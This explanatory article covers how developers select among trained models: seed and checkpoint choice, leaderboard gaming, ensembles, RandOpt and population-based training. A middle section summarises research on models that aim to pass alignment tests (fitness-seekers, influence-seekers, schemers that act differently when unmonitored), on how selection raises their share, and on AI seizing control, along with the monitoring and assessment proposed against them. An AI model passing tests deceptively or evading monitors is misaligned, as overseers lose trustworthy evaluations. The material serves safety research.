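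Lewontin's three conditions all hold if a laboratory builds more new models from one base than from another, because trained models vary and copies inherit much of that variation. If the laboratory starts its next pretraining run from random weights, only the data, code and settings pass on, and most of what was distinctive about the old run's refusals disappears.

### Developers as selectors

*I Know What I Don't Know* (2026) trained seven seeds for each subject area and used the one with the best validation accuracy (accuracy on data held back for checking) in all later experiments. In the five areas for which the averages are clear, the chosen seed's validation accuracy was 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points above the average of the seven. Some of that small gain is probably luck, because it is measured with the same score used to choose the seed.

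Other papers avoid selecting the best run. For some of its models, *LeCompass* (2026) kept the run with the median validation error out of three. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) evaluated the final checkpoint of every run and didn't use validation scores to choose.

Developers can also choose within a single run by keeping the checkpoint that scores best. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports both the best checkpoint's score and an average over ten consecutive checkpoints. The average also involves some selection. The ten checkpoints normally come from the end of the run, but the researchers moved the window earlier whenever its last score fell more than 2% below the mean of the previous nine, which leaves out some late collapses.

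Commercial developers also have an incentive to select among versions of a model. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people vote on pairs of answers from different models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a company can test many versions there privately and publish only the best. In its simulations, a family of models with a lower average score ranks above a better family when its developer enters several versions and the other developer enters only one.

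### How much a choice can achieve

If scores follow a bell curve, the expected advantage of the best run grows slowly with the number of runs. Choosing one of N equally likely runs conveys at most log₂N bits of information, the same limit that applies to one round of natural selection.

| Runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Bits, at most | True advantage with a noisy test |
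|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.6 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.0 | 2.29 |

The last column assumes that the test's random error is as large as the real spread among the runs. Each measured score is the true score plus an error, and the top-scoring run usually has both a good true score and an error in its favor. If the true scores have variance T and the errors have variance E, only a fraction T/(T + E) of that run's measured advantage is real on average. Breeders use the same formula to predict how much of a selected animal's advantage its offspring will inherit.

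In the refusal rates that Chang and colleagues measured, the averages for the 25 data collections had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and a single model typically lay 3.44 points from its collection's average. If a developer trained one model on each of ten such collections and picked the data behind the best model, that model would score about 7.6 points better than average, but the data would really be only about 3.8 points better. Training three base models on each collection would raise the true gain to about 4.7 points but require 30 pretraining runs. If 30 comparable collections were available, training one model on each would take the same number of runs and raise the gain slightly more, to 5.1 points.

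But if the developer releases the winning model itself instead of training a new one on the same data, most of the 7.6 points are real, because the developer keeps the gains from a lucky pretraining run.

The bell curve describes results poorly when runs either succeed or fail, as in the grammar experiment. If each run has a 10% chance of acquiring a skill, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% with ten runs and 88% with 20. Choosing among runs can therefore yield a skill that a single run would probably miss. But a developer can train the runs one after another and stop at the first success, so repeated single trajectories can achieve the same result as a population trained all at once.

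Cost limits the number of runs. Chang and colleagues cite ten pretraining runs of 7-billion-parameter models that each took about 15,000 GPU hours. Stopping bad runs early would save money, but van der Wal and colleagues couldn't reliably predict a run's final accuracy from statistics of its weights until at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps were complete. Repeating only the later training is much cheaper, but the resulting models vary little in what they refuse, with a correlation of 0.984.

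Natural selection accumulates much more information than a single choice does because it repeats. Ten rounds of choosing the best of ten could convey up to 33 bits, as much as one choice among ten billion runs. For this to happen, each winner has to pass on its advantage, and its copies have to vary again before the next round. Developers who keep improving one line of models do something similar, but a single choice among finished runs adds only a few bits to what gradient training has already built.

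### Choosing by an alignment test

A few bits could still matter a lot if they separated safe models from dangerous ones. A post from March 2025, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, describes a hypothetical developer with many training methods, only 10% of which produce aligned models, meaning models that pursue the goals their developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer can discard models that fail and try new methods until one passes, which takes between five and six attempts on average.

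The post contrasts this with adding the test to the training objective. If every misaligned model that fails is close to a misaligned model that passes, gradient descent will probably make the small change needed to pass and leave the misalignment in place, so the chance that the model is aligned stays near 10%. The post gives the example of someone who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. They can find one by asking passers-by to translate a sentence, but if they announce the question on a poster, people who speak no French will look up the answer.

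This is a good argument for keeping some tests out of training, but the 50% figure depends on the assumptions. The post acknowledges that if only 1% of models are aligned, and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, testing raises the chance of getting an aligned model to 2%.

A commenter raised the more damaging problem that the methods may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every method works, and a 90% chance that it's hard and none does. A model that passes the test on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If it passes only after two others have failed, the chance is about 1%, because the failures are strong evidence that alignment is hard. A developer who keeps trying until something passes ends up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as with no test. The number of failed attempts therefore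 matters as much as the final result, and someone who sees only the released model can't know that number.

A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to the sharp line between training and testing. Ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, so developers must decide which ones to train on and which to hold back. Holding a measure back keeps it useful for detecting problems, but can also lead to more failures and more retraining.

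The quality of the test is often unknown as well. *calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something different if the test catches 60% of problems than if it catches 99%. If all the failures are genuine, the true rate of problems is 5% in the first case and about 3% in the second.

### Models that aim at being chosen

So far, misaligned models have passed only by accident, but some might pass because they aim to. *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the term "fitness-seeker" for an AI that aims to do well in training or to be selected. The idea builds on the behavioral selection model.

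One kind of fitness-seeker wants a high reward on its current task. Another, an influence-seeker, wants to be the model that the developer deploys, and will give up reward for that. Redwood Research considers the two about equally plausible. Either goal is simple and works in every training situation, but a schemer has to keep reasoning that good behaviour now serves its long-term goal. Training might erode that extra reasoning because the reasoning never changes what the AI does.

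A developer could expose a reward-seeker with an "honest test", which truthfully offers the AI control over its own reward in a sealed environment. A reward-seeker that believes the offer will accept, even if this means the developer won't deploy it. An influence-seeker will decline because it wants to be deployed. If developers keep removing the models that accept, they may be left with models that are harder to catch.

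A simple calculation shows how selection alone could cause this. Suppose that, out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and pass any given test 90% of the time, 5 want to be chosen and always pass, and the other 85 are misaligned in more obvious ways and pass 5% of the time. The table shows how many remain on average if the developer discards a model after its first failure, assuming that test results are independent.

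| Tests so far | Aligned | Want to be chosen | Other misaligned | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 85 | 10% |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 4.3 | 49% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 61% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5 | 0 | 41% |

Testing helps a lot at first because it removes the clumsy models. After that, it mostly removes aligned models that fail by bad luck. The number of models whose goal is to be chosen never increases, but their share rises from 5% to 59%.

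However, the calculation begins with five such models, and choosing among finished models can't create more of them. Picking one model out of 100 multiplies the chance of getting a rare type by at most 100. If one run in 10,000 produced an influence-seeker, even the worst way of choosing would select one only 1% of the time. The danger is therefore serious only if training often produces influence-seeking motives, or if developers change their training methods each time a test fails, which repeats the selection.

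Redwood Research suggests that reinforcement learning could produce influence-seekers directly, and that developers under competitive pressure might keep adjusting a visibly misaligned model until the warning signs disappear. It also says that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise, and expects real motives to be mixtures. One possible remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to cheat in general.

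A later post, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, argues that most fitness-seekers would be safer than schemers because developers could often satisfy them with few resources, different instances would have little reason to help one another, and many would reveal themselves early by grabbing reward. Its main near-term concern is work that looks good only where someone can check it, which would be especially harmful in safety research because much of that work is hard to check. Current models already do some careless work like this, but Redwood Research acknowledges that this doesn't prove they are fitness-seekers, since they may lack good habits for tasks that gave them little feedback in training, or not try very hard at them.

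The post also describes how fitness-seekers could become more dangerous over time. One instance might adopt a more ambitious goal and spread it to others through shared memory, or an outsider might win their cooperation by offering what they want. Very capable ones might seize control simply to guarantee their reward. The proposed defences include better reward signals, agreements that give an AI what it wants in return for good behaviour, and using one copy to monitor another. A reward-seeking monitor has no obvious reason to protect the copy it is watching, since it cares only about its own reward.

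### Assessing the whole training run

A final model can pass its tests because developers tried many times or because it has learned what testers look for, so interpreting the results requires knowing how it was trained. Some safety researchers therefore want outside assessors to examine whole training runs. The assessors could test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and reward signals, and review a record of what the developers noticed and how they responded. When cheating appears during training, a developer might fix the faulty reward and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or add examples of better behaviour and continue. Each response can be reasonable, but a long series of them selects for models in which developers notice no problems.

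Testing checkpoints from earlier in training may help because a scheming model may be easier to catch while it is still learning to scheme. Early on, it might write out its plans in its reasoning or misbehave when it mistakes a monitored situation for an unmonitored one. Further training could penalize those mistakes and shorten the reasoning, so that the finished model shows neither sign. The developer may then have no copy of the model that does, unless someone saved the earlier checkpoints.

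Supporters of such assessments admit that this sequence is only somewhat more likely than not. A model might never reveal itself, or might still be easy to catch at the end. Nobody has yet seen a competent schemer emerge in ordinary training, so assessors don't know exactly what to look for. They would also need access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. Testing checkpoints on the company's own computers would expose the least. A log of failed tests and the changes that followed could be partly redacted and still show whether the released model was the first to pass or the tenth.

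## How does an ensemble differ from an evolving population?

A developer who trains several models can keep them all and combine their answers instead of picking one. Researchers call a group of neural networks trained independently from different seeds a deep ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gave the standard recipe, which is to start several networks (five by default) from different random weights, train each on all the data in its own random order, and average the probabilities they predict.

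The aim was to make networks less overconfident. If the members disagree about an unfamiliar input, their averaged prediction spreads its probability over several answers. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, an older way to make members differ, made the results worse, probably because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

### Why averaging helps

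Suppose each of M members makes errors with the same variance, and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the summed errors consists of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times as large as a variance. Averaging divides the sum by M and so divides its variance by M². The average prediction therefore has

1/M + ρ(1 − 1/M)

times the error variance of one member. With five members and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.2. Extra members soon stop helping: at a correlation of 0.5, ten members give 0.55, and no number of members gives less than 0.5. An error that all the members share stays in the average at full size.

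*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses an exact rule of this kind for the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and two models give the right one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The averaged prediction of 0.7 scores 0.18, and this improvement of 0.08 equals the variance of the two models' predictions, added up over both answers.

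### Separate runs and samples around one run

An ensemble therefore needs members that make different mistakes. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared two ways of getting them, using networks that classify small photographs. The first was to train several networks from different seeds. The second was to train one network and collect nearby variants of it, for example by moving its weights in random directions or by using earlier checkpoints.

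Variants from one run gave similar predictions even when their weights were far apart, while separate runs gave clearly different ones. The networks were also tested on images of a kind absent from their training data, using a disagreement score that is zero when all predictions match. Separate runs scored 0.384. Checkpoints from one run scored 0.153, variants found along random directions scored 0.155, and two ways of sampling from a bell curve fitted to the weights at the end of the run scored 0.087 and 0.034. The advantage of separate runs was larger for harder problems and stronger networks.

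The copies in evolution strategies (ES) also surround a single solution, so on this evidence they are probably less varied than the solutions from a few separate runs.

### Could one larger network do the same?

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four copies of a standard image network with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newer, harder set. They also improved on a single small network on much the same images, and the correlation between their gains across the ordinary images was 0.81.

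Abe and colleagues also questioned whether disagreement among members is a special warning of unfamiliar input. Members disagree more on unfamiliar images, but single networks are also less certain about those images. Among images on which single networks were equally uncertain, members disagreed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. The researchers still considered ensembling a reliable way to improve a model, because training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy.

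*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes ensembles as widely regarded as the best practical method for measuring uncertainty. For language models, whether an ensemble or one larger model is better seems to depend on which resource is scarce. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that most ensembles do worse than one larger model with the same total number of parameters or the same training compute, although the gap generally shrinks with scale.

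Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, got the opposite result when data was scarce. They limited training to 200 million tokens, which their models read 8 to 16 times, and put no limit on computing power. From models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, they estimated that a single model of any size could not get its loss below 3.43. They estimated that the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would fall toward 3.34 as more models were added, and an ensemble of three already had a loss below 3.43.

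These limits are extrapolations, and a theoretical study of repeated data gives reason to treat them cautiously. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), ensembles outperformed single models at large budgets when single models were limited to a certain width. When single models could be up to 16 times as wide, the widest one outperformed the ensembles of narrower models.

Kim and colleagues also compressed an ensemble into a single model by distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of others. The distilled model, with 300 million parameters, kept 83% of the benefit of an eight-member ensemble and also beat the estimated limit of 3.43. A single parameter vector can therefore provide much of an ensemble's benefit, at least when the ensemble is trained first.

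### Diversity without reproduction

The members of a deep ensemble differ, and some perform better than others, but none is copied or removed because of its score. In an ensemble of five networks, the worst still gets a fifth of the vote. The differences among members improve the combined prediction but play no part in the search for better networks.

Copying successful members would undo some of the benefit of an ensemble. If one of the five equally good members in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5, were replaced with a copy of another, the copied network would have two fifths of the vote, and the error variance would rise from 0.60 to 0.64 times that of a single member. If copying continued until one network's descendants filled all five places, the result would correspond to fixation, which is how a beneficial mutation succeeds in a population, but the ensemble would be no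 better than a single model.

A member's own score is also a poor guide to its value in the group. Kim and colleagues found that the best training settings for a single model were not the best for a large ensemble. Training each member for longer, with less weight decay, lowered the ensemble's estimated limit from 3.34 to 3.27, even though each member overfitted more. Selection that scored each model alone would therefore favour the wrong settings for an ensemble.

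As with other repeated runs, a developer could train the members one after another and get the same ensemble, so it doesn't matter that they exist at the same time.

### Random guesses that vote

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, March 2026) describes RandOpt, a method that adds selection to an ensemble. RandOpt makes 5,000 copies of a pretrained language model and adds a little random noise to all the weights of each copy. It scores every copy on 200 practice problems and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. It calculates no gradients, and all 5,000 tests can run at once because no copy depends on another's result.

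They tested models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on seven tasks, giving each method the same training compute. The table shows percent accuracy on the arithmetic game Countdown and the school mathematics set GSM8K. All the models had already been trained to follow instructions, and OLMo 3's training data is public.

| Model and task | Before | Better of PPO and GRPO | ES | RandOpt, 50 votes | ES, 50 votes |
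|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 10.8 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | 39.9 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 54.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
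| OLMo 3 7B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |

RandOpt clearly rivals standard methods here, but the comparison favors it in two ways. First, RandOpt had 50 votes per question while PPO and GRPO had one answer, and Gan and Isola report that voting improves the other methods too. Second, the reinforcement learning results look weak in places. On Countdown, PPO and GRPO did not improve the Llama model, whereas Qiu and colleagues, who tuned the settings for each model, reached 51.3% with a Llama model of the same size.

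Gan and Isola's explanation is that a large pretrained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of slightly different models, many of them better at some particular task. As Qwen models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of copies with random noise added to their weights that at least matched the original on GSM8K rose from 0% to 64%. The copies were mostly specialists, since noise that helped with one task often hurt another. Random guessing around untrained weights achieved almost nothing.

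Some of the improvement is only in how answers are formatted. On the GSM8K test, RandOpt corrected the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to 12.3% of the questions. For another 19.0%, the original model's answer was already the right number but in a format that the checker rejected.

### Noise in the outputs instead of the weights

In October, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but questioned the explanation. Adding noise to just one of the model's layers produced much of the improvement. They then left all the weights unchanged. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Dufour and colleagues gave each ensemble member its own list of random numbers, one per token, and added them to these scores at every step and for every question, so each member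 consistently favored some tokens over others. They selected members and took votes as before.

The table shows their results for OLMo 3 7B, in percent, with 50 votes for every method except the original model. Members were selected from 5,000 candidates in the weight-noise version and from 1,000 in the output-noise version. The last column shows the result of voting among ordinary random samples from the original model, with no selection.

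| Task | Original model | Noise in weights | Noise in outputs | Vote without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| USPTO (types of chemical reaction) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

When both kinds of noise had 5,000 candidates, the difference between them was not statistically significant in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each kind did better in three of the other six. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from varied outputs, selection and voting, and don't require special experts among the nearby weights. They add that such experts may still exist, and that models with more than 7 billion parameters might behave differently.

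The last column is the strongest evidence against the original account, because it suggests that voting alone produces most of the gain in a strong model. Gan and Isola also tested voting without selection, but got only 66.8% on Countdown with the same model, compared with 92.1% here. The gap probably comes from how the two groups sampled answers, since Dufour and colleagues report that the amount of randomness in sampling can matter a lot.

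The results also seem to conflict with the finding that variants around one solution make similar predictions. One likely reason is that an image classifier makes a single choice per picture, while a language model writes a long answer in which one changed token can alter everything after it, so small differences between members can lead to quite different answers.

Selection still helps weaker models, whose unselected answers are often wrong. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, voting alone reached at most 34.3%, while weight noise with selection reached 37.4%. Dufour and colleagues prove that selection can help only if a member keeps the same noise from the practice problems to the test. Ordinary sampling draws fresh randomness for each question, so good luck on the practice problems does not predict later answers. The requirement to keep the same noise is a weak counterpart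 to Lewontin's condition of heredity, because whatever made a member succeed has to carry over.

### How often do good neighbours exist?

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), published in November, gave a more favourable account of the thickets. The researchers drew 300 random weight perturbations per model, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of GSM8K problems, and tested those on another set. In 12 of 18 models, at least one of the 20 still beat the original. On average, though, only about a fifth of the selected copies did, so most of them had scored well on the first set by chance.

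Their explanation is that a pretrained model can already do the task and only needs a push in the right direction, so random noise succeeds when it happens to supply one. To test this, they trained one vector for each layer and added it to the model's internal state for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while LoRA, a common fine-tuning method with far more trainable parameters, reached 74.5%.

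They checked this on nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, by measuring how far they could change the trained push before it stopped working. Random search never found a copy that improved the behaviour where there was least room for error, but did so in 17% of cases where there was most. This supports the idea that useful settings surround a pretrained model, but doesn't show that RandOpt's gains depend on them, because noise in the outputs works about as well.

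### One round of selection

RandOpt is closer to evolution than a deep ensemble is, since it discards 4,950 of its 5,000 copies based on their scores. But the 50 survivors have no offspring, because the algorithm never adds new noise to them to see whether the results score even higher.

On these tasks, RandOpt's single round nearly matched ES, which spent about the same number of trials on 167 rounds of 30 copies and moved its centre after each round. When both methods used 50 votes, ES scored higher in 26 of Gan and Isola's 42 combinations of model and task, RandOpt scored higher in 15, and they tied in one. However, RandOpt's results levelled off as the number of copies grew, and Gan and Isola suggest that further progress may require searching farther from the starting weights. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) explores a search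 in which earlier scores guide the choice of the next perturbation.

A second generation matters most when an improvement needs several steps. Suppose a task requires two changes, each of which helps by itself and appears independently in one of every 1,000 randomly perturbed copies. Only one copy in a million has both, so a single round of 5,000 has a 0.5% chance of producing one. Voting can't make up for this, because no voter has both changes. If the algorithm instead tests 2,500 copies, picks one with either change and perturbs it 2,500 times, the chance of getting both rises to about 91%, provided that the new noise doesn't destroy the first change.

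## What changes when models in training are copied and replaced?

Population-based training (PBT) repeatedly selects and copies models while gradient descent trains each of them. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* because developers usually choose training settings such as the learning rate in advance, although the best values may change during training.

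### Population-based training step by step

The algorithm starts with several models, each with its own random weights and settings, and repeats four steps:

1. Each model takes many ordinary gradient steps with its current settings.
2. The algorithm scores each model, for example by its validation accuracy.
3. If a model ranks in the bottom 20%, the algorithm overwrites its weights and settings with those of a model picked at random from the top 20%.
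4. The algorithm multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, so a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 0.08 or 0.12.

The inner loop takes gradient steps, and the outer loop scores models, copies them and changes their settings. The interval is the number of inner steps between two rounds of copying.

PBT meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, because the models differ, better ones leave more copies, and the copies resemble their parents. Unlike an animal's offspring, each copy also inherits everything its parent has learned.

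Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the effect of copying with two parameters, a and b, and the score 1.2 − (a² + b²), which is highest when both are 0. Two models started at (0.9, 0.9), but one model's gradient steps shrank only a and the other's shrank only b. Trained separately, each ended with one parameter still at 0.9 and a score of 0.39. The score reached 1.2 when the weaker model copied the stronger one's parameters every four steps and slightly changed the direction of its own steps. Most of this gain came from the copying. A model that copies a small a from its partner and keeps shrinking b can reach a point that neither would reach alone.

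Larger experiments compared PBT with the same number of separate runs with randomly chosen settings. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional games, PBT raised the best agent's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance. On English-to-German translation, where people had already tuned the settings heavily, the test BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose only from 22.30 to 22.65. PBT was less reliable with small populations. With 10 agents, it did worse than the separate runs on two of four Atari games, but with 80 it did better on all four.

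In tests on four DeepMind Lab levels, copying weights alone beat the separate runs on two levels and lost on the other two. Adjusting settings alone beat them on one. Only the full method, which does both, beat them on all four.

### One surviving lineage

In each of the two populations with a published family tree, all the final models descended from a single starting model. This outcome, called fixation, doesn't prove that that ancestor started out better than the others, because copying and replacement can only reduce the number of surviving lineages. Several lineages lasted a long time before they disappeared, so the search explored alternatives for a while.

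The ancestry of the winning model is also a single path of gradient steps, along which only the settings changed abruptly, because copying doesn't alter the weights. If a developer knew when to change each setting, one run could follow much the same path, apart from chance differences such as data order. The population helps find the path by trying several continuations and dropping those that fall behind. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that a developer could train the members partly in turn, which would take longer but keep the savings in computing power. The developer would still have to store several models.

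PBT can also drop a continuation too early. Lowering the learning rate often improves a model's accuracy quickly, but keeping the rate high for longer can lead to a better final result. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains that PBT can end up with worse results than a good hand-tuned schedule if it selects on current accuracy. The outer loop compares models over longer periods than a single gradient step, but these comparisons still don't show which model will be best at the end.

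### Eight language models with a shared stock

Until recently, researchers used PBT mostly for reinforcement learning outside language models, including game-playing systems. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it on Qwen language models. They used a 4-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks and a 9-billion-parameter model on a fourth, and later repeated one of the first three with the larger model. All the models learned by reinforcement learning from automatically checked results. They compared a population of eight learners with eight independent runs, using the same starting model and the same amount of computation for both groups, about 2,100 GPU hours each on most benchmarks.

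The four benchmarks were Enigmata (logic puzzles), Nemotron (a mixture that includes mathematics, science questions and programming), Gaia2 (tasks for a personal assistant) and AppWorld (everyday tasks that a model completes by writing code to operate apps).

Their algorithm copies models more cautiously than the original PBT, because scores on small validation sets are noisy and frequent copying makes the learners too similar. It compares learners that have used equal amounts of computing time, and considers changing only the worst two of eight. Suppose the best learner scores 80% and the standard deviation of the scores is 3 points. If one of the worst two is more than 4 points behind the best, the algorithm replaces its weights. A learner between 1.6 and 4 points behind keeps its weights but gets altered settings, and one closer than that continues unchanged.

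A replaced learner takes its weights from one of the current top three or from a saved earlier model that scored at least as well as the current best. The saved models are a form of standing variation, since a learner can return to a state that no current member is in. For each setting, the algorithm keeps the learner's old value or takes the donor's with equal probability, then may alter the result. The learner therefore gets its settings from two parents but its weights from only one. In the eight-learner Enigmata run, the algorithm replaced weights 82 times.

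The population had a higher average test score than the independent runs on all four benchmarks. The table shows test results for three of the benchmarks, in percent, averaged over the last fifth of training. A dash means that Xu and colleagues report no such run. AppWorld has a normal and a harder test set.

| | Enigmata, tuned start | Enigmata, poor start | Nemotron | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, harder |
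|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, same settings | 75.4 | 40.9 | 49.3 | 77.0 | 56.8 |
| Independent runs, varied starting settings | 75.8 | – | 45.9 | 75.6 | 52.7 |
| Settings change during training, no copying | – | – | 52.2 | 77.8 | 56.5 |
| Copying, settings never change | 77.7 | 70.1 | – | – | – |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.6 | 76.4 | 60.6 | 84.7 | 63.2 |

The poor start used plausible but badly chosen settings, including a learning rate twice the tuned value. With these settings, the independent runs improved at first, then got much worse and never recovered.

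### Is the gain from copying weights or from better settings?

On Enigmata, copying produced most of the gain. From the tuned start, copying alone gave the whole improvement of about two points, and changing the settings too added nothing. From the poor start, copying alone closed 82% of the gap between the independent runs and the full method, and changing the settings closed the rest. In the copying-only experiment from the poor start, all eight learners kept the same bad settings throughout and differed only by chance. Copying helped because it replaced learners that had got worse with ones that hadn't yet.

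On Nemotron and AppWorld, changing learners' settings without copying between them achieved little. But this version also kept learners from adopting one another's successful settings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of copying weights.

In another Nemotron experiment, Xu and colleagues combined the population's final settings into one fixed set, using the median for numerical settings and a majority vote for the others. They then trained eight new independent runs with it. These runs did better than the original independent runs but worse than the population, so good final settings explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it.

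It is still unclear whether the population helped mainly by changing settings during training. In the Enigmata run, the population's typical learning rate rose early and then fell, and later in training the learners tended to sample more answers per puzzle. Fixed settings can't reproduce these changes. Jaderberg and colleagues found something similar in DeepMind Lab, where training with PBT's final settings from the start did worse than letting PBT change them along the way. Testing this explanation would require a fresh run that uses the winning lineage's settings and changes them at the same times. If that run matched the population, the population's main contribution would be a schedule that a single trajectory could follow.

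A second useful control would be a single learner that returns to its best saved checkpoint whenever its score falls far enough. Much of the benefit from the poor start was recovery from decline, and a single learner might recover this way too. However, it could not continue from a luckier learner's progress.

### The best model or the average model

Comparing average scores favours the population, because its worst models are replaced during training, unlike those in the independent runs. A developer who needs only one model would compare the best from each group, so the next table gives the test score, in percent, of the model with the highest validation score in each group.

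| | Independent, same settings | Independent, varied settings | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata, tuned start | 78.0 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron | 56.8 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 78.5 | 72.8 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, harder | 68.4 | 51.1 | 64.2 |

On the tuned Enigmata start, the best independent run did as well as population-based training (PBT). On Nemotron, independent runs with varied settings scored poorly on average, but the best came within two points of the population's best. When Xu and colleagues repeated the PBT run with a new seed, its best learner scored 60.1, almost the same as the best varied run. PBT's clearest advantage was on AppWorld's normal test set, but an independent run scored higher on the harder test set.

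The AppWorld comparisons are noisy, however, because the validation set has only 55 tasks. The learner with the lowest validation score in the population scored 67.2% on the harder test set, compared with 64.2% for the learner with the highest validation score.

Eight members of a population provide less evidence than eight independent runs because they share ancestors, so the repeated Nemotron run is valuable. Its average was 59.8%, close to the original 60.6% and far above the 49.3% of the independent runs. With a 9-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark, the population averaged 63.8% and the independent runs 55.0%. The best learner scored 64.1% in the population and 59.4% among the independent runs. PBT is a good way to avoid failed runs, and its best model is sometimes better too.

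### Rewards that the gradient leaves out

One of the settings in these experiments was the evaluation temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are during validation and testing. The outer loop can improve this setting because it affects the validation score, but gradient steps can't, because it has no effect on the answers the model gives in training. With the temperature fixed, the population's average on Nemotron was 58.6%, slightly below both ordinary runs.

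That is harmless, but an outer loop may also favour behaviour that the inner loop discourages. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their main example is a news recommender that tries to predict what each reader will click. It can become more accurate by predicting better, or by changing its readers so that they are easier to predict. Developers might try to prevent the second by rewarding each action only for its immediate result. Krueger and colleagues asked whether adding PBT would undo this.

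They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier game between cooperators and defectors. Here a learner plays against its own move from the previous round. The table gives the learner's reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round, whatever it did in the previous one, but lowers its reward by 1 in the next. Constant cooperation therefore earns 0 per round, and constant defection earns −0.5. A short-sighted learner should defect because it gives no weight to the next round.

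Each learner had a single parameter, which set its probability of defecting. The inner loop used REINFORCE, a basic gradient-based reinforcement learning method, with no weight on future rewards. REINFORCE alone almost always led to defection. With PBT added, learners often ended up cooperating, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying.

### Why copying favours cooperation

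PBT scored each learner only on its reward in the last round of the interval, which seems as short-sighted as the inner loop, but it compared learners with different histories. A learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it's more likely to be in the better row of the table. The inner loop's gradient instead compares two moves after the same previous move, and defecting always wins by 0.5.

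For example, a learner that cooperates 90% of the time earns an average of −0.05 per round, and one that cooperates 10% of the time earns −0.45. In general, a learner that cooperates with probability p earns an average of (p − 1)/2 per round. Learners with higher p therefore earn more, although each could raise its immediate reward by lowering p. Under the covariance rule, selection favors cooperation even though each learner's own gradient points toward defection.

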